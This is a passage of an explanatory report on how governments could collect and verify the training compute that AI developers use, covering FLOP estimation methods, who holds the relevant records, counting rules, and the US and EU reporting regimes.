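# Compute reporting by AI developers: data sources, verification and privacy

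## What compute reporting is and who holds the records

Compute reporting means telling a government how much computing power an organisation has used to train an AI model. The duty to report falls mainly on developers, the organisations that train the models, though some rules also apply to companies that rent out the machines. A developer knows more about its own training than anyone else, but it often doesn't own the chips, building or power supply. The companies that do own them also keep records, to send invoices, honour warranties and find faulty machines. A government that wants to check a developer's figure has to look in those records, although they weren't designed for that purpose.

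### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) with rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a piece of data, such as a passage of text, through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. The amount of compute depends on the network's design and number of weights, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses it, and the training algorithm. Developers then refine the model on smaller datasets and use it to answer requests, which is called inference.

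Training a model consists mostly of multiplication and addition. A single calculation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and it differs from the total as speed differs from distance. Some writers abbreviate FLOP/s as FLOPS, which can be mistaken for the plural of FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this abbreviation, and its example limits are 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of linked computers and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run.

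A compute threshold gives such a number legal effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity such as training compute with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act sets the value at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10²⁶. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, so running a model for a billion users would not by itself take a company over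 any of these thresholds.

### Why regulators use compute

The usual argument for regulating AI through compute is that chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, and a regulator has little hope of tracking the copies. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to regulate. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a big building that draws a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can refuse access to them. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires.

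Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate how much each customer bought. A regulator can therefore cover much of the world's AI compute by dealing with a few firms. Reporting thresholds also reduce the number of developers a regulator must deal with, since few organisations can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

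Critics of compute thresholds mostly object to inferring risk from compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers. Some defend thresholds if regulators implement them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for danger, and others would accept them in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. Statistics on how people use a released model may track risk better than compute does, but they are hard to collect, while compute is easy to measure. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms lower the compute a given capability requires, and that a specialised model could be dangerous at a small scale. These objections are stronger against using compute to restrict training than against using it to find out who is training, although a reporting threshold would also miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

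Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as "quantifiable", meaning that it can be easily measured, reported and verified. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing regimes all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check whether the figures are accurate or whether a company has disclosed every run. They can both be right, because an outsider with access to the machines could count the operations, but no regulator yet has routine access.

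### Identity, amount and use

A reporting system has to establish who the developer is, how much compute it used, and what it used the compute for. Heim and colleagues treat these as separate technical tasks with separate evidence, which they call identity verification, compute accounting and workload classification. They propose that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, act as intermediaries between developers and regulators.

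A customer's total compute use doesn't show how much went into any one model. Suppose a customer rents a block of chips for three months. It could train one very large model, train a dozen small ones, or train none and use the chips to serve users. The invoice would be identical in each case, but only the single large run might cross a threshold. The customer's total is therefore only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, and a real developer's models can fall far below it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

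An account may be in the name of a subsidiary or shell company, but a regulator usually wants to know the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

### One training run and the companies around it

Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas, is a convenient example for following a training run because outsiders have documented it well and different companies fill the roles there. Suppose OpenAI trains a model at the site.

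Nvidia designs the chips and has them fabricated by suppliers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Its sales ledger lists the buyer, the chip model and the quantity. A server maker usually builds the chips into racks before they reach a data hall. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the American compute provider uses only Nvidia's graphics chips and buys its components through individual purchase orders, with three suppliers accounting for 60% of its purchases in 2025. Each of those suppliers can tell which buyer placed an order and when the goods left, but not how the machines were used afterwards.

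At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and provides the compute, while Crusoe, a data-centre company, developed the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computing equipment at about 103 megawatts in each of the eight buildings, or 824 megawatts in total, with capacity equal to roughly a million H100 chips by November 2026. The operator of such a building knows its tenant and monitors its power and cooling equipment, but has no business reason to know what software the tenant's customers run. CoreWeave, also a compute provider, leases most of its space, does not control how the owners operate it, and relies on them by contract for some of the equipment and utility data it needs.

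Oracle, the compute provider, has a contract with OpenAI and can measure the machines' chip-hours, power use and network traffic from outside. OpenAI has the training logs, code and data. The utility meters the electricity it supplies. The Abilene site has a 200-megawatt substation and a one-gigawatt substation, but it also has a gas-fired power plant, so the utility's readings may not cover all the power the chips use.

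| Holder | Record it keeps in ordinary business | Questions the record answers | What the holder cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales ledger: buyer, chip model, quantity, date | Amount, as a ceiling on what the buyer could use; identity of the direct buyer only | Where chips go after resale; what anyone runs on them |
| Server seller | Purchase orders, delivery addresses, serial numbers, warranty claims | Amount, again as a ceiling; identity of the hardware's buyer | Who rents the machines, and for how many hours |
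| Data-centre operator | Leases, power and cooling readings, entry logs | Identity of the tenant; amount, roughly, from power | The tenant's customers and their jobs |
| Electricity supplier | Connection contract, meter readings | Amount, very roughly, for a whole site | How tenants divide the power; power from on-site plants; the use of the chips |
| Compute provider | Customer accounts, invoices for chip-hours, power and network measurements | Identity of the account holder; amount; use, by inference from patterns of activity | Code and data; capacity that the customer rents elsewhere |
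| Reseller | Its own customer accounts and invoices | Identity of the next customer in the chain; amount resold | Often the hardware measurements; any further resale |
| Developer | Training logs, code, datasets, budgets | Identity, amount and use | Little about its own run; on rented machines, the building's meters |

Only the developer can answer all three questions from its own files, but it is also the party whose report a regulator wants to check. The compute provider is the next best source. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that, to optimise their services, they often already collect measurements that an analyst could use to distinguish training from other work. The providers' ordinary terms keep them from inspecting customers' code and data.

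### Owning, renting and reselling

When a developer owns its data centres, one company fills most of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, owns a vast stock of them, rents some to cloud customers and houses a leading developer, Google DeepMind. When DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines, no independent compute provider bills it for the chip-hours, so no second company has its own records of the run. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the chips Google owns serve DeepMind, other internal work and outside customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and attributes the width of that range to uncertainty about how Google divides its stock. Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to cover such cases, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by calling its usage internal.

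Compute use is easiest to check when a developer rents from a single provider, because the provider keeps its own records of the same run. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. However, large developers tend to have strategic partnerships with their providers, and a provider that shares the developer's interest in a low figure is a weaker check than an unrelated company.

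The hardest case is a developer that rents from several providers, perhaps through a reseller. If it splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three providers, each sees 4 × 10²⁵ and has nothing to report under a threshold of 10²⁶. Using all three at once is awkward because, with the technology that Heim and colleagues describe, the chips for a large run need to be in one place. It is simpler to use them in sequence, saving the half-trained model and continuing training at the next provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report in a standard form, so that someone can add up their figures, and that they record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total operations it uses. A customer with enough chips to cross the threshold within a normal training period would then attract attention even if it left early.

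Resellers add a second problem, because the provider's customer records name the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Such chains are common. CoreWeave's customers, for example, include several of the largest cloud companies, which are also its competitors. The US export rule of November 2026 covers services provided through intermediaries, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now have to learn about their customers' customers.

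Companies' roles also change over time. SpaceX, whose AI arm trains its own models, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The developers of a site next to Stargate Abilene planned it as an extension for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, the site went to Microsoft instead, after reported interest from Nvidia and Meta. Anyone relying on a building permit from the planning stage would have identified the wrong user.

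### Keeping, reporting and checking a record

A provider can store two years of a customer's usage data without reporting any of it to the government. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases providers should keep the data and hand it over only under an existing legal power, such as a warrant. For very large training runs, they see a case for providers reporting without being asked.

Verification means testing a report against evidence that the reporting party does not fully control. The provider's invoices for the same weeks may qualify, but a developer's own logs do not, however detailed they are. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes two things companies might want to prove. A developer may want to show which chips it used for a model and for how long. A chip owner may want to show that nobody used its chips for a large unreported run. The chip owner has the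 harder task, because evidence about one declared run is not enough. The owner has to account for all the chips that could have been used in another run.

Data quality is how well a record suits its use, including whether it is accurate, complete and timely, and whether different firms report in the same unit. Even a truthful figure can be unsuitable. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little over ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind those gigawatts grew about seventeenfold, so a reader who used gigawatts as a direct measure of compute would have missed nearly half of the growth. Ambiguous wording can also make a record harder to use. When an Oracle executive announced in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to its customer, Epoch AI had to assume that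 "delivered" meant chips were in place and ready to run.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Compute providers collect customer and usage data for billing, marketing, maintenance, fraud detection and existing legal duties. Under this rule, a provider that wanted to search its billing records for unreported training runs would first have to show that this use is compatible with the original purpose, or point to a law that permits it.

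## How training compute is calculated and how accurate the figures are

Every training-compute figure is an estimate, including a developer's own. A developer can work out from the model how many operations its training required, or work out from the chips how many operations they performed. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues point out that neither method gives the exact number, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets affect it. A regulator doesn't need the exact number unless a run falls close to a threshold. Decisions about which computing to count make a larger difference to the figures.

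### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense model uses all its parameters (the weights) on every token, and for such a model the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four. A token counts each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that used 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

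Take an illustrative model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under 10²⁶.

The formula omits most of the computation for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but for ordinary training the omission is small. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model about the same size as the illustrative one. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used very long texts for only about 5% of training. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

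A developer can apply the formula before training starts, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. Outsiders often can't apply it, since many companies treat both numbers as trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. No training run reaches it, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish. Suppose the developer of the illustrative model has 16,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and achieves 40% utilisation. The chips together perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they take about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days, to reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

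Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips and the 66 days but has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs, which would put this run between 2.7 and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%, which would put it between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Another possible error is using the wrong peak speed, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. An analyst who used the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run would report 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the illustrative model, twice the correct figure. Developers often mix formats within one run, and they then need to use the right peak speed for each phase.

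### How far the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models for which developers had published enough detail to use both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would typically be within about 20% of each. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in one figure, but not of a mistake that affects both.

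Such mistakes are likely, because the two figures are less independent than they appear. Developers usually measure utilisation by comparing the tokens they process per second with the number they could process at peak speed. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which comes from the model-based formula. Anyone who puts this utilisation into the hardware formula therefore gets the model-based figure back. If the illustrative developer falsely reported 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the matching utilisation would fall from 40% to 20%, and both methods would give 1.8 × 10²⁵. A regulator might find 20% suspiciously low for such an expensive run, but it is within Erben and colleagues' range. The comparison is a better check if the regulator has its own evidence of utilisation and a compute provider confirms the chip-hours.

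Experts disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI uses the model-based method when it has enough detail about the model, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sets out counting principles in its *Issue Brief*, which also describes the model-based method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues want both figures but mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, since it is simple, covers every training technique and reveals less about the model's design. Much of the disagreement comes from who makes the estimate, because developers can measure utilisation while outsiders have to guess it.

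### What goes into the count

Before using either formula, someone has to decide which compute to count toward the model. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission asks for cumulative compute, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's shorter list of principles doesn't address several newer techniques. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

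| Computing | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | No rule | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not counted | No rule | Not counted, but running the parent for the new model is |
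| Training a separate reward model | Not counted | No rule | Usually not counted |
| Existing models combined into one | All counted | All counted, if the developer then trains them together | For a mixture of experts, only the largest |

All three sets of rules count operations equally, whatever their number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore add up to twice as much training compute per day on the same chips. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one. They are less consistent about experimental networks with 1-bit weights, for which they suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. They derive this number from the energy each operation uses, which can fall without any change in the number of operations.

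The Commission and the Forum both leave recomputation out of training compute. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again later. The extra work doesn't improve the model, but the chips still perform it, so a hardware-based figure will be too high if the utilisation rate used to calculate it includes recomputation.

**Sparse models.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the subnetworks, so only the active parameters count. If the illustrative model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. Treating it as a dense model would overstate the figure tenfold. The hardware method avoids this error because chips spend no time on inactive subnetworks.

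**Failed runs.** Developers try out many designs before the main run and discard most of them. The Commission excludes this work on the grounds that it improves the final model only through what people learn from it. OpenAI's 2024 split between experiments and final runs suggests that a correct report may cover less than half of a developer's research compute. Hardware faults during the main run matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but one estimate cited by Erben and colleagues is that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

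**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens for the illustrative run, this would add 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the total. But developers often keep only the best samples, and the Commission counts the rejected ones too. If the developer kept one sample in ten, the model would have to generate 10 trillion tokens, and the addition would rise to 22%. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, which was trained on an unusually large amount of it, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text,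 and everything after it is post-training.) Erben and colleagues would rather exclude reusable synthetic data, since an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it, but they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities to count.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears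 to lead to the same result. Language models used to need little reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

**Fine-tuning and combined models.** Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and it often takes very little compute. When the research institute AllenAI adapted a model that had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, one fine-tuning stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much. A cumulative count, however, also includes the compute used to train the original model. The rules differ more on combined models. If a developer built a mixture of experts out of ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, the Commission would count 10²⁶ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would count 10²⁵. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining many models of similar size, though they had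 seen no evidence of this.

In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, its parent. Every rule that addresses distillation excludes the compute used to train the parent, even though the parent's training largely determines how much the small model can learn. According to the Epoch AI article, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If the illustrative model served as a parent and was never released, a smaller model distilled from it using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be under the EU threshold.

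### The margin of error

The Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers have to notify it once they know a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

For the illustrative run, a report of 3.6 × 10²⁵ could mean that the true figure is anywhere between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵. A developer that knew only that its utilisation was between 30% and 50% would still meet the standard. The error would have no legal effect in this case, because the whole range lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. But an honest report could put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. For example, a developer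 that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The Commission's margin limits the error in the total. The other proposals contain percentages that look stricter, but these concern different things. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and intends this for minor operations such as adding bias terms. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asked about one.

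The counting rules can matter more than the margin of error. Two developers could train identical models, measure everything perfectly and still report figures more than 30% apart if one followed the Commission's rules on synthetic data and the other followed those of Erben and colleagues. Anyone comparing reports from different countries would need to know which rules each developer used.

### Estimates of undisclosed compute

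Many developers publish no figure for training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Nine of the questions concern computing, including the compute used for the final training run, the total including experiments, the type and number of chips, and the compute provider. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

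That fall partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions, added companies that had never taken part, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed its compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025. The index covers only public disclosure, so a company could score zero on compute and still have given the figure to the Commission, which keeps such information confidential.

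For models without a published figure, researchers often turn to Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI uses the two standard methods when it can find the inputs. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

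When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI can estimate the compute from the model's test scores. It takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve relating their compute to their scores on each test, and uses the curve to find the compute that would correspond to the undisclosed model's scores. The method assumes that the developer trained about as efficiently as the others. If the developer found a better technique, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI recommends excluding these estimates from research on how compute affects test scores, because that would be circular: the estimates are themselves calculated from an assumed relationship between the two.

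Epoch AI labels its records by confidence, and each label stands for a 90% interval. Applied to an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the labels mean:

| Label | Possible error, up or down | Range for the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

Even the top label leaves open whether this run crossed 10²⁶. The intervals can overstate the doubt, because Epoch AI also labels a record "Confident" when the developer published the figure itself, and because one label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, according to whichever is least certain. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, since it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. A regulator could use such estimates to decide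 whom to question, but hardly to prove that a developer's report was wrong by 30%.

The database can't easily show what share of the largest models has a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. A model therefore needs an estimate to make that list, and a very large model about which nothing is known would be missing. The public graph has the same limitation because it plots only models with an estimate.

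### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even an accurate compute figure may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The case for using compute is that models given more pre-training generally get better at predicting text and tend to perform better on average across many tasks. But Erben and colleagues note that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. As algorithms improve, the models that cross a fixed threshold become more capable each year, while others that would once have crossed it now fall below it.

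The Epoch AI article argues that newer training methods have weakened the pattern further. Its main example compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o additional reinforcement learning in step-by-step reasoning, which likely used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. However, some of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

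Tools such as web search and code execution let a model solve problems it can't solve alone, without increasing its training compute. A developer could add these tools after filing its report.

Defenders of thresholds reply that critics expect too much of the compute figure. Heim and Koessler, in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use a threshold only to pick out models that deserve closer study. Crossing it would lead to notification, tests and risk assessments, whose results would determine the developer's obligations. They say compute suits this first step because developers can measure it early and it correlates with capability and risk. The Epoch AI article accepts much of this but warns that compute could become a poor way even to choose which models to study.

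That warning is more serious for some techniques than for others. Reasoning training is less of a problem than it appears from the test scores, because a cumulative count includes the original model's compute. If GPT-4o was over a threshold, then a model built on it is too, however little compute the extra training used. The reported figure would understate how much the model had improved, but the regulator would still know to examine it. The regulator could miss a model if its developer started from a small base model and made up the difference with efficient training. The same could happen with distillation, because the rules leave out the parent model's compute, so a capable model can stay below the threshold.

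Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but regulators would have to assess many more models overall. Erben and colleagues thought the EU threshold was already too low and suggested raising it to 10²⁶ to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on the basis of its own assessment, but it needs evidence other than the compute figure, such as test results or the number of users.

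## What developers must report to governments

A developer's own declaration is the easiest evidence of training compute for a government to get, and often the most detailed, but it comes from the party the government wants to oversee. Declaring a model above a compute threshold brings extra duties, so developers have little reason to exaggerate. A figure just below the threshold deserves a closer look because it spares the developer those duties. A developer that files nothing is even harder to catch than one that underreports, because the regulator has no document to check.

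Some reporting laws require developers to report their compute figures. Others use compute only to decide which developers must report on other matters, such as safety tests or incidents. Under these laws, the developer privately compares its own figure with the threshold, and the regulator may never see the calculation.

### The US survey and the proposed rule

The United States created the first national scheme through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing very large models or owned the computers needed to do so. (A separate part of the order dealt with compute providers' foreign customers.) The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president find out whether American industry can supply the armed forces. Under that law, officials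 can demand reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. By September it had initial answers from major developers and compute providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The survey could reach only companies that BIS already knew about, but the rule BIS proposed that month (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to identify themselves.

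Two activities would have triggered the duty to report:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, building or possessing a computing cluster whose machines communicate at more than 300 gigabits per second and can in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

The cluster limit excluded the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros, but the proposal didn't specify a number format. About 101,000 H100 chips would reach the limit at their 16-bit peak speed, or half as many at their 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, and its owner would not have had to report it, although the developer would still have had to report the training run. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a lower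 threshold of 10²³ operations.

Every quarter, companies would have emailed BIS a notice covering the following six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed everything planned until 15 October, so the government could have learned of a large run before it began. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to finish an incomplete filing and seven days to answer requests for clarification.

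If a company that had reported once had nothing to report in any of the next seven quarters, it would also have had to confirm that in writing. This would have made concealment riskier, because a developer hiding a large run would have had to make a false statement, rather than stay silent and later claim that it misunderstood the rule.

The questions would have covered training plans and security, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which experts try to make a model do harmful things). They didn't cover the amount of training compute, so BIS would have learned from a notice that a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations but not by how much, unless it used its power to add questions. The executive order was more specific about clusters, requiring reports of their location and total computing power.

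BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined. With 15 respondents, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

The Washington think tank ITIF accepted in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. A summary of the same submission, Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), also objected to the use of compute thresholds. Other commenters wanted BIS to rely less on companies' own reports. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute,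 an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, proposed a registry of large collections of chips, which BIS could compare with the notices it received. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked for a way for employees and outsiders to report voluntarily, and warned that a sudden advance could occur between two quarterly reports.

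The registry is the more useful of these ideas for finding a developer that files nothing, because a large collection of chips with no matching notice would be a reason to ask questions. An employee's report could also expose a false answer, but only if someone who knew the facts came forward.

The proposal included no routine check of companies' answers, though BIS could have used its powers to inspect records and take testimony if it became suspicious. According to Mondaq (2024), a company that failed to file could face a demand for the information, criminal prosecution or both. Under the Defense Production Act, the penalty for wilfully failing to comply is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the main deterrent would have been the threat of prosecuting individuals.

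The quarterly reports never began. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and BIS hadn't completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act didn't depend on the order, but the revocation removed the instruction to collect this information and the accompanying thresholds.

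A later order, of 2 June 2026, instead calls on American developers to give the government access to their newest models 30 days before release, according to *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council on AI. Early access lets officials test what a model can do, but they would learn little about how much compute the developer used.

### Notification and documentation in the EU

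The EU collects compute figures. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

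The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. For a model that qualifies through its compute, this means a compute figure, calculated under the Commission's counting rules, and some support for it. The developer can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models classified this way.

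A developer that believes it is below the threshold doesn't notify anyone. Its figure may still exist in a second record, the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep and give to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) on request. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model, so the documentation covers many models that no developer has to notify. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include:

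- the computing resources used for training, for example the number of floating-point operations;
- the training time;
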